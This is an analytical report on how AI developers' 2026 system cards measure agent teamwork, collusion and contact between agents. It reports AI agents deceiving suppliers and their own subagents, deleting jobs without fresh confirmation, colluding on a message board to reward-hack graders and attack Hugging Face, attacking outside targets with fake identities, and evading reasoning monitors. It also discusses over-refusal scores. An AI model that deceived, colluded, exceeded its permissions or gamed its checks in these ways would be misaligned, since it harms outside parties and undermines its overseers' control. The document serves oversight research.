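| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

The Mythos 5 figures come second-hand from a reader's list of the scores in Anthropic's card. *mythos 5 just got released*, a Natural 20 newsletter, credits the 93.3% to asynchronous subagents. The 90.5% for Opus 5 is the team's score minus the reported gain.

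Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the best team score rose by 7.0 points and the best single-agent score by 6.8. Judging by these scores, the teams improved almost entirely because their members did. Anthropic changed its settings between cards, so the decimals are unreliable, but the pattern fits the earlier expectation that any stronger model will score higher on teamwork.

The scores also depend on how well Anthropic catches answers that have leaked onto the web. Anthropic first scored the Opus 4.6 team at 86.81%. A better detection method then flagged 11 problems that the agents had solved by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, and the team still got 8 of the 11 right. For Opus 5, a Claude model and an automated pipeline scanned the runs afterwards, and Anthropic counted every flagged problem as wrong.

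### Fifty-seven dimensions of behaviour

Anthropic covers conduct in its alignment assessment, where the broadest test is an automated behavioural audit. One model, the investigator, probes the target model in a simulated scenario. The investigator can write the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), play the user, invent tools and their results, write text as if the target had said it, and rewind to try again. In some sessions the target also works with real tools on an isolated computer. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions from about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten.

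The judge scores every transcript on "several dozen" dimensions, whatever the scenario. The card defines 57 of them, grouped here under shortened versions of Anthropic's headings.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Harm and misuse (20) | Misaligned behaviour in general, against Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have), in Claude Code, and in graphical interfaces; cooperation with human misuse; deceiving users on instruction; obeying harmful system prompts; cooperation with exfiltration or safeguard-tampering; continuing from planted harmful turns; accepting unverifiable authorization; fraud; help with military-grade, biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons; controlled substances; harmful sexual content; cyberoffense; undermining liberal democracy |
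| Uncooperative behaviour (3) | Overrefusal; ignoring explicit constraints; reckless tool use |
| Misleading users (8) | User deception; sycophancy; encouraging delusion; evasiveness on controversial topics; misreporting inputs; important omissions; hiding bad or lazy work; false claims of completion |
| Other concerning behaviour (10) | Whistleblowing; self-preservation; self-serving bias; evidence of misaligned goals; indirect evidence of misalignment; unsanctioned contact with third parties; probing boundaries; internalized propaganda; bypassing approval; proposing security shortcuts |
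| Reliability of the assessment (6) | Consistency; coherence between actions and views; unfaithful thinking; illegible thinking; spoken evaluation awareness; adherence to causal decision theory |
| Character (10) | Good for the user; supporting autonomy; creativity; admirable behaviour; fun; intellectual depth; warmth; character drift; discouraging tone; condescension |

In this part of the card, "cooperate" and related words nearly always concern the model's behavior toward people rather than other agents. Anthropic reports among its main findings that Opus 5 "cooperates with misuse less than all other models we tested". This refers to helping human users with something harmful, so a lower score is better. "Uncooperative behavior" refers to how the model responds to the people instructing it. Opus 5 refused harmless requests less often than Opus 4.8 but slightly more often than Mythos 5.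 It ignored explicit limits about as often as Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's example, a reminder told the model to get fresh confirmation before deleting anything, but it treated an earlier request to clean up as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs.

The honesty definitions are just as narrow. "User deception" means unprompted, intentional deception of human users, and "fraud" means helping humans commit it. Neither covers what Opus 5 did in the market simulation, where it lied to a supplier on its own initiative by inventing rival quotes. A model could do that regularly and still have an excellent score for user deception. The general score for misaligned behaviour might reflect such lies, because Anthropic describes it as a catch-all, but only if some of the scenarios put the model in a negotiation.

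One of the 57 dimensions does name another AI in its definition. "Cooperation with exfiltration or safeguard-tampering" scores how willingly the model complies with a prompt, "nominally provided by another AI instance", to help undermine a safety measure or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an unauthorized server. This dimension tests for collusion against the agents' principals, and would detect the kind of compliance with another AI system's instructions that reviewers found in Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports no significant regressions in this group of dimensions for Opus 5. However, the investigator writes the message, so the test involves no second agent with plans of its own.

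Causal decision theory, in the group on reliability, has a less obvious connection to conflict between agents. An agent that follows this theory considers only what its own choice will cause. Suppose seller A in the two-seller game knows that B is an exact copy of itself. If A reasons causally, it takes B's choice as given, sees that cutting its price pays more either way, and cuts. B does the same, and each earns 6. If A instead treats B's choice as a mirror of its own, it compares earning 10 when both hold with earning 6 when both cut, and holds its price. Anthropic credits the idea for the dimension to a 2024 dataset of questions on such problems by Oesterheld and colleagues. The audit therefore includes a score that bears on how two Claude models might treat each other when their interests differ. However, it scores a style of reasoning in whichever scenarios call for it and doesn't record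 what two agents did. Mirror reasoning also isn't always desirable, since it would make it easier for two copies to sustain a cartel.

Averaging makes changes in rare kinds of scenario hard to see. Suppose 16 of the 1,600 descriptions involved bargaining with another agent, and a new model behaved so much worse in these that each score rose by five points out of ten. The average would rise by 0.05. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores reflect the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. It describes the mix only in outline, as attempts at misuse, opportunities for misaligned behaviour, routine use with simulated users, and other exploratory settings.

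### What the reviewing model found

Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, access to many internal Slack channels, and the ability to use subagents. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft contained material misrepresentations or left out important concerns, and included its answer in the card.

Mythos 5 judged the draft honest and often self-critical but named two main shortfalls. The first was that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass its subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. The second was that the draft played down how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Mythos 5 recommended that Anthropic acknowledge the audit's limited coverage of multi-agent settings as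 a limitation of the assessment.

Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and wrote that it planned "to include analysis of multi-agent and subagent settings" in the future. The review's closing line mentions revisions made in response. The finished card acknowledges the thin coverage in the review and in Anthropic's reply to it, but not in the list of key findings or the description of the audit. Someone who reads only that Opus 5 is Anthropic's "most aligned model to date" on the audit would not learn about the gap.

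The review has obvious weaknesses as a check, since the reviewer was an Anthropic model from the same family as Opus 5 and Anthropic controlled what it could see. But it revealed, as outsiders could not have, that staff had reports and early measurements of a fault between agents that the draft did not discuss. Anthropic published the criticism without the measurements, so the rate at which Opus 5 relays unchecked claims is unknown.

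The fault also shows the limits of the team benchmarks in the same card. Graders for BrowseComp and ProgramBench have an answer key or hidden tests. A customer who asks a team of agents for a market study has neither, so if the lead repeats a helper's guess as fact, the customer can't easily notice.

Relaying unverified claims is poor supervision by the lead agent and harms the user, but it does not involve agents with opposed interests. Anthropic could therefore carry out all of its plan by studying subagents, without testing how Opus 5 responds to an offer or a threat from another firm's agent.

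### The follow-up in September

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September, 39 days after the Opus 5 card. This time Anthropic states the limitation in its own text. The introduction to the alignment assessment gives "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios" as an example of a blind spot, and a new section lists seven blind spots. The entry on multi-agent scenarios notes that models increasingly work alongside other models as subagents or peers. Anthropic approximates these scenarios by having the investigator play the other agents, and concedes that this may not reproduce realistic dynamics.

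The advantage of having the investigator play every part is control. An investigator can put much the same bribe or threat to each new model, whereas Andon Labs' market results depend on which rivals are in the round. But the investigator's job is to draw out bad behaviour, and with no shop to run or money to lose, it has no reason of its own to keep a bargain. A cartel that forms slowly over months of trading is also unlikely to appear in such a session.

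The audit grew to about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenario descriptions. Anthropic kept the same 57 dimensions and added measures of sandbox escape (breaking out of the closed test environment) and motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 reviewed this draft too. It objected that the list of blind spots omitted some gaps that staff knew about, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours, but its published summary did not mention multi-agent settings this time.

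Anthropic did publish findings about conduct between agents, but they came from monitoring its staff's use of the model, not from a designed test. In one case, a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. The subagent assigned to post it refused to act without direct orders from the user. In its reasoning, Fable 5.1 described the subagent's objection as "a peer's message isn't consent". Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and wrote to it in the user's name, claiming that the user had written the review personally and did not want to be asked again. The user had written only the word "post". Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check on risky actions, blocked the command.

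Here one AI agent deceived another that was working on the same job for the same user. The subagent was protecting the user's right to decide, and the lead agent lied to get around it. If the lie had worked, a team benchmark that scored only finished jobs would have counted the job as a success. The case also qualifies the argument about shared goals, because copies that share a goal and have nothing to bargain over can still clash when one acts as a check on another.

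Anthropic found behaviour of this broad kind, working around safety checks and sometimes overstating what the user wanted, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In fewer than 0.001%, the model planned scripts that would launch other agents with permission checks switched off. These are shares of all traffic, most of which presumably gave the model no occasion to do either. They don't measure how often Fable 5.1 lies to a subagent that has just refused it, and that rate could be far higher. Anthropic adds that the model may be slightly more prone than before to distort the user's intentions when it instructs subagents, though changes to its internal safeguards and subagent instructions might explain the difference.

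Anthropic also tests whether a model grades work more generously when told that Claude produced it. Mythos 5.1 did so slightly, making it the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this favouritism. This falls short of collusion, but it matters when one Claude model has to judge or police another, as when Mythos 5 judged the audit of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic shortened the multi-agent section in the September card, dropping the team version of BrowseComp and keeping ProgramBench, where the subagents again scored highest. Even these teams were not purely copies of one model. In 72% of runs, Opus 5 took over at least one turn after Fable 5.1's safety classifiers were triggered, though this affected under 1% of turns overall.

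Five weeks after stating its plan, Anthropic had described the gap more fully and reported some conduct towards subagents. It had mentioned peers with different goals but reported no results for them. Anthropic said it was actively working on the blind spots, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 later in September. Judging whether it kept to the plan requires checking the cards for those models too, because a designed multi-agent test could have appeared there first.

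## GPT-6 Astra: contact between agents measured as a fault

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic listed multi-agent scenarios among its own blind spots. In the section "Unintended Agent-to-agent Communication", OpenAI reports two tests of what a model does when it can contact agents it has no reason to deal with. OpenAI developed both after its own agents found one another during a test in July and attacked another company together.

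### The July incident

Before releasing a model, OpenAI measures how well it can attack software. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off and intended each agent to work alone.

OpenAI traces the contact between agents to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in a software store shared by many agents, asking whoever had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to agents using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline,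 closed some of the gaps and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet see how much the contact between agents mattered.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened after agents set up a new board on 8 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the attackers ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model not intended for release, and the internal model drove most of the activity. The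 agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Judged purely as teamwork, the board was a success. Agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of tricking the automated scorer into passing them. One agent became the main coordinator, and in its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had taken on work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and according to OpenAI their protocol helped them resolve conflicting actions. Some put their own task at risk to run experiments whose results would help the others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result "a sprawling hierarchy".

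These agents would have scored high on a cooperation measure that did not account for outsiders, although they were colluding against Hugging Face and OpenAI, their own principal.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part during the same month that it broke its own price agreement in the vending Arena. Another agent's success did it no harm on the message board, but every sale it won in the Arena came from a competitor. How a model treats other agents in one of these settings is a poor predictor of how it treats them in the other.

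The outside investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators report that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticise these terms of access. They also mention an agent that worked out what another was probably doing, judged it malicious and decided not to take part. About 500 agents on the board never joined the attack, but many may have finished before it began.

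OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. Reward hacking (getting a good score by unintended means) and persistence on tasks that seem impossible are familiar from single agents. The other two are "unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another", and the two tests in the Astra card roughly correspond to these.

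### Thoughts about other agents

To test whether a model tries to find other agents, OpenAI reused a set of very hard ExploitGym problems. Each also contained a honeypot, a tempting second target that OpenAI had planted in the surrounding infrastructure and that the agent has no permission to attack. OpenAI then examined the models' written reasoning for speculation that other agents might be present and reachable. It found such speculation in 43% of a representative subsample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in under 4% of Astra's. Astra "arguably attempted" to make contact in 0.2% of runs.

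GPT-5.6 Sol is the natural model to compare Astra with, because it took part in the July attack and the test problems closely resemble those it was working on then. But the 43% counts thoughts about making contact, and OpenAI doesn't report how often Sol tried to do so in this test, so Astra's 0.2% has no comparable figure.

The comparison also assumes that both models write down what they consider. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra tends to produce shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, and more often leaves it empty or nearly so. Astra is also much better at controlling what its reasoning contains. When told to follow a rule such as using only lowercase letters in its reasoning, it complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. If both models considered contacting other agents equally often, but Astra wrote the thought down only one-eleventh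 as often as Sol, that alone would explain the gap between Sol's 43% and Astra's 3.9%. That is an extreme case, and Astra's behaviour on the message board suggests a real difference, but these two percentages can't show how much of the drop is a change in what the model is inclined to do.

### The planted message board

The second test gives an agent a browsing task but no working internet connection. The agent can reach only a simulated message board, stored in the browser's local cache, where OpenAI has posted instructions that encourage the reader to do something improper, such as disclosing private information, promising future favours or approving illicit access. OpenAI records whether the model finds the board, whether it tries to communicate with the apparent peers there, and whether it carries out an improper instruction.

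OpenAI reported rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra at launch. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, and on 29 September it added dots, always-on assistants that run on Astra. The rates for the four models cover only runs in which the model found the board.

| Model or product | Found the board | Tried to communicate | Followed an improper instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
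| GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 96% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | at least 96% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | at least 96% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| dots (Astra) | not given | 0% | 0% |

Astra and GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate about equally often, but only GPT-6 Sol followed the board's instructions. A model's willingness to communicate with unfamiliar agents is therefore a different trait from its willingness to obey them, and OpenAI was right to score the two separately.

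OpenAI treats the two as faults of different severity. It describes the interaction as something the user neither requested nor desired, so all contact is unwanted. But in a later analysis of the same runs, OpenAI counts a run as correct if the model finds the board and does not comply with the instructions. By that standard, Astra's 27% count as correct. OpenAI doesn't report what Astra wrote in those runs. It may have asked for help with the browsing task or warned the others that the instructions were improper, and a reader would judge those messages differently.

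The scores probably exaggerate the gap between the two generations. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised the test to elicit unintended behaviour, but doesn't name the model it used for the revisions. If it used GPT-5.6 Sol, the test would be fitted to Sol's weaknesses, and a newer model with different weaknesses would look better than it is. OpenAI also says it built two of its other alignment tests after Astra had finished training, but doesn't say so about this one.

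An agent that posts a question on the test's board gets no reply, and nobody assigns it work, thanks it for a contribution or warns it off. In July the agents' goals shifted over several days of the kind of exchange the test lacks. The test covers an agent's first few minutes on a board, but not what happens after it becomes a member.

### Limits OpenAI states, and suspicion of a test

OpenAI says that neither test covers contact between agents that belong to the same user and run in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Here the harness is Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI noticed this behaviour in internal testing but gives no rate for it. It is the most likely kind of contact for a programmer who has four Codex agents working on one project. One agent might helpfully tell another that a file has moved, or it might falsely claim that the user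 has approved a deletion, much as Fable 5.1 misled its own subagent.

Astra's suspicion that it is being tested makes its good scores harder to interpret. OpenAI had an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the reasoning for signs of "oversight gaming", in which a model considers how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that in a way that spoils the result. OpenAI ran this check on the message-board test, among others, and only on runs with an apparently good outcome. Overall, Astra sometimes showed more oversight gaming than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes less.

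OpenAI counted thoughts about other agents on the honeypot problems, where both models reasoned about grading and oversight considerably more than in replays of ordinary coding work. In Astra's case, this was mostly reasoning about whether the task was impossible on purpose. An agent that suspects a trap has good reason to leave other agents alone. The honeypot results don't show whether such an agent would also do so in an ordinary, badly configured system like the one in July.

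Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, saw the same trait in its six scenarios. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning contained remarks about being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, because of these remarks and its short testing window, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Its scenarios concerned deception and sabotage, so the percentage doesn't apply to the message board, but the same caution about low rates of misbehaviour applies there.

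The card also shows that a model that makes no attacks in one test may still make them in a similar one. Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's honeypot problems. The UK AI Security Institute put it into simulated cyber challenges where an internet connection seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, and made honest contributions to a project so that the developers would trust a malicious one later. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not yet say how much this affected its behavior.

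A seller that proposes a truce it means to break is also trying to win trust in order to exploit it. The developers in this test were simulated outsiders whom Astra had no permission to deal with, so Astra's behavior counts as an attack, not bargaining. It is still the strongest evidence in the card about how Astra can treat a party whose interests differ from its own.

### Other agents elsewhere in the card

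The card has a few other results involving a second agent. One concerns auto-review, a Codex feature in which another model checks risky commands and can refuse them. OpenAI tested what an agent does immediately after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. The right response is to accept the decision and either look for a safer way or stop, so the test measures obedience to a supervisor.

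One category in a set of simulated office tasks is unauthorised external communication, such as sending a message that the user did not approve. Astra did this in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.9%. Under the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask, the rates were 1.4% and 8.4%. In a replay of internal coding work, one of Astra's more serious faults was setting up a recurring agent with every available permission and no need for approval, although the job required much less.

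The report uses teams of agents only as a means of testing other abilities. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents in a test of how well it could attack hardened software, and reports the result for the whole system. OpenAI didn't compare this with a single agent's result, so it isn't a measure of team performance like the ones Anthropic reports for BrowseComp and ProgramBench.

The labels for the card, in the version that includes the 29 September appendix, are as follows.

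| Kind of measure | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Team performance | Mentioned | Subagents used in cyber tests, with no single-agent comparison |
| Bargaining | Not found | |
| Cooperation between agents with different goals | Not found | |
| Unwanted contact and collusion | Reported | Reasoning count, message board |
| Crisis escalation | Not found | |

Apart from privilege escalation, words with the stem "escalat-" refer to accounts that OpenAI sends for closer review or to calming human users who may be at risk.

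OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), makes seven points about Astra, including that it is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention OpenAI's tests of contact between agents.

### When the user wants contact

OpenAI does not regard all contact between agents as bad. One section of its incident report is headed "Communications between agents are not inherently problematic, but have the potential to create risk". In a separate account of the incident, OpenAI says it intends most of its agents to stay isolated during training and testing, but for some fraction of samples it switches on features that let a model delegate work to other agents and let those agents talk. So OpenAI wants contact within a team that has one job, and tests for contact with agents outside the team. Agents that work for different people but have good reason to deal with each other fit neither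 category.

This gap matters in practice for dots, which each have their own computer and browser, follow up by email, text message and Slack, and keep working without a prompt. Their confirmation policy restricts contact with agents outside their own ecosystem unless the user explicitly asks for it. This may explain why dots never communicated on the planted board, while Astra in Codex did so in 27% of runs. The restriction is a sensible default against manipulation, but some users will ask their dots to contact outside agents.

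Suppose one user tells a dot to sell a piano for at least $600, and another user's dot has $800 to spend on one. The owners have permitted the exchange, and any price between the two limits leaves both better off than no sale. The seller's dot might invent a rival bid to push the price up, or agree on $700 and then back out when somebody offers $750. Or both dots might hold out until the buyer goes elsewhere. OpenAI's tests cover only whether the dot should be talking to the other one at all, so they don't measure how likely any of this is.

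In the tests for dots, outside parties appear mainly as attackers. Human testers posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other automated agents to trick a dot into leaking data. In each of 100 runs, an automated attacker sent 166 malicious emails among 334 harmless ones, and no attack succeeded. One check on Auto-review tests whether the reviewer stops a dot from entering an agreement that the user has not sufficiently approved. OpenAI reports no test of whether a dot keeps an agreement that the user has approved.

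The contact tests also lack a safeguard that OpenAI uses elsewhere. It plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. The message-board test has no second measure like this, so a model that always ignored other agents would get the best possible score. GPT-6 Luna had the best record of the four models. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's high scores for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) reflect a broader tendency to refuse. Luna's silence on the board may have a similar cause, or it may just explore less, as it found the board less often.

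OpenAI could add the second axis using its existing test tools. Testers could put a legitimate message on the board, perhaps a request to share a limited resource from an agent whose user has approved the contact, and have a second model write the replies. They would then score whether the two agents reach an agreement and keep it, and whether either gives away private data. In other alignment tests, OpenAI has already given Astra simulated deadlines of up to a year, a clock and a way to wait. The same set-up could test an agreement that lasts for months, with a chance to cheat each week.

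### OpenAI's other cards

The contact tests are new. OpenAI says they are still in development and draw on its August report on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was already competing in the vending Arena in July, so its card cannot have included the tests at launch, and its scores of 84% and 52% come from testing a model that customers were already using. OpenAI had known since late May that agents were leaving each other messages, but it was an attack on another company that led it to cover the subject in a system card. None of the thirteen works in the Astra card's reference list is about conflict or cooperation between agents.

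The Astra card gives only indirect evidence about whether OpenAI's earlier cards, which go back to GPT-4's in 2023, included bargaining tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains why it dropped several older tests, including two sets of prompt-injection tests, three cyber evaluations and two on biological design, but none of the tests it lists as dropped involves interaction between agents. If the GPT-5.6 card had included a bargaining test, OpenAI would probably have reported a new score or explained why it dropped the test, but it does not promise to list everything it drops. The absence of both is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 and almost none about GPT-4, and it would not justify the label "not found" for either card.

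OpenAI has extended the same document to cover the models and products that came after Astra. Within four weeks of the message-board test's first appearance, OpenAI had included it in the appendices for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots. Those appendices don't update the count of thoughts about other agents or measure contact between agents that belong to the same user.

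## Google, Meta, xAI and the developers of open-weight models

Outside Anthropic and OpenAI, xAI comes closest to reporting how a group of agents behaves, because it sells a model that customers can use either as a single agent or as a team of subagents. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, gives some safety scores for both configurations. The card is eight pages long, while Google's two main documents on Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September, total 231 pages. A Chinese research institute has tested for collusion in models from seven developers, including Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

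### Grok 4.20 alone and in a team

xAI doesn't describe how the team works. The card gives no number of subagents and doesn't explain how they divide a job or settle a disagreement. It does give six scores for both modes. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.01 | 0.02 |
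| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changes its answer after a misleading hint | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Shifts its view to suit the user's opinion | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Most of the differences are small. The user jailbreak rate seems to double, but xAI rounds to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to two percentage points.

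The calibration gap is larger, and the team's stated confidence was a worse guide to its accuracy than the single agent's. xAI asked the model expert-level questions and had it state its confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. It sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence, then measured how far the average confidence in each band was from the share of answers that were right. xAI doesn't explain why the team did worse. Perhaps subagents that reach the same wrong answer treat their agreement as confirmation, which would make the team more confident but no more accurate. That would resemble the fault that Mythos 5 raised about Opus 5, which passed on its subagents' claims without checking them. But the calibration score counts distance in either direction, so an underconfident team would also score badly.

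The card gives 25 scores for the single agent and 6 for the team. The 19 scores with no team equivalent include those from every test in which the model acts as an agent with tools. In AgentHarm, testers ask a model to carry out plainly malicious tasks such as fraud, and Grok 4.20 carried them out in 30% of cases. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the attack succeeded 33% of the time. xAI explains only one of the missing team scores, the one for lying under pressure. That test replaces the system prompt, which would interfere with the instructions that each subagent needs.

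The first lesson in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups, so the single agent's scores may not hold for the team. In one of its cases, a hacking group divided a cyber campaign among subagents to get past safeguards. xAI's refusal test would not reveal a weakness to this tactic because it consists of single requests that are obviously harmful.

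Hidden instructions could also be a bigger problem for a team than for a single agent. Suppose four subagents each read a different web page, each page contains an attack that works 33% of the time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one subagent obeys is 1 − 0.67⁴, or about 80%. The lead agent might catch the problem or pass the bad instruction on to the others. xAI could test this by running AgentDojo on the team.

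xAI attributes Grok 4.20's benchmark results partly to its "multi-agent capabilities", but the card doesn't compare how many tasks the team and the single agent complete. Team performance is therefore "mentioned". A search of the card's text for bargaining, agreements between agents, collusion and escalation finds no test and no mention, so the label for those four kinds of measure is "not found". The stem "cooperat-" appears only in "cooperation with misuse", which, as in Anthropic's audit, means helping a human do harm. These labels apply to the April card, not to cards for later Grok models.

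### A game with one winner

The card does include one contest between two models, a test called MakeMeSay that OpenAI developed. The attacker has a secret codeword, which it can't use, and has to get the defender to say it. The attacker loses if 15 turns pass without success or if the defender guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI doesn't give the number of games, and if each model played a hundred, the difference could easily be chance.

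xAI concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did poorly on a particularly simple test. The choice of opponent supports this to some extent, since the defender was a version of the older, smaller Grok 3 Mini with its reasoning switched off. The score says much less about bargaining. One side's win is the other's loss, so the two models have no deal to find and no promise to keep. The attacker also has orders to manipulate, so the result measures skill and not inclination. The skill itself would be useful in a negotiation. A buyer's agent that can steer a seller into naming its lowest price is doing something quite similar.

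Another test in the card is relevant to escalation, though the dispute is between the model and the party it works for. In an automated audit built on a tool from Anthropic, xAI placed Grok 4.20 in scenarios where the operator was doing something highly unethical, such as intentionally flooding a village, and recorded how often the model took unprompted action against the operator. The rate was 14% when the target was a user and 4% when it was xAI, compared with 23% and 12% for Grok 4. A measure of escalation would also record whether the model had milder options, such as refusing or warning somebody, and whether it tried them first, but the card gives only the overall rates.

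In the same audit, Grok 4.20 went along with system prompts that encouraged misuse in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI describes the increase as a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts more closely. In market simulations like the vending Arena, such a model might also respond more strongly to an order to maximise profit like the one Opus 4.6 received, but xAI reports no test of this with rivals.

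### Google's vending record

Gemini 3 Pro finished Vending-Bench 2 with a balance of $5,478, the record until Opus 4.6. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* reported that this was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1. The balance was publicized as a performance score, and it doesn't show whether the model told suppliers the truth.

### Argon's 14 pages and 217 pages

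Google publishes short model cards and longer safety reports. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, the cards summarise results that the safety reports give in full. A result's absence from a card is therefore weak evidence that Google did not measure it.

The cards also refer to one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for more about known limitations. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) similarly relies on *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which Google describes as containing more essential information than earlier cards. Sixteen of the Gemini cards listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page are dated 2026. Anyone reporting "not found" for a Flash model has to follow these links, and Google may have updated any of the documents since.

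Argon has a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report. The blogger thezvi welcomes this difference in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is mostly organised by the dangers in the company's safety framework, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from page 21, cyberattacks from page 33, harmful manipulation from page 40 and loss of control from page 63. An alignment assessment begins on page 90, starting with specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach.

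None of the headings up to that point mentions bargaining, collusion, escalation or other agents. But headings can be a poor guide to what was measured. In the Opus 5 card, the heading of the only audit dimension that involves another AI doesn't mention that AI. A similar measure would most naturally appear in Argon's alignment assessment. The headings alone aren't enough to justify either "reported" or "not found".

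According to thezvi, the assessment of alignment propensities is new in this report, as are overall assessments of loss of control and of how far Google DeepMind has automated its own research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is meant to address severe risks from "high-impact capabilities". The propensity assessment matters because it adds evidence about what the model tends to do.

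The method in Google DeepMind's older *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* also favours dangers that have a human attacker. The company looked for scenarios in which the model could give "threat actors meaningful uplift" with weapons of mass destruction, drawing on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement. It conceded that the resulting estimates of harm are highly uncertain. This kind of search would miss a ruinous price war between two loyal agents, because no threat actor is involved.

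OpenAI's tests would be difficult to use on Argon. Google can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the company's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, at which it might be able to evade human oversight. thezvi reports that Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat a monitor of that reasoning when it has a motive, though its performance on hard tasks suffers somewhat. He also describes much higher evaluation awareness, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. A count of how often Argon writes about contacting other agents, like OpenAI's count for Astra, could be low for reasons unrelated to what the model would do.

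The safety report is long but still hard to interpret. thezvi often couldn't work out what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever made Argon look better, most clearly on flattery.

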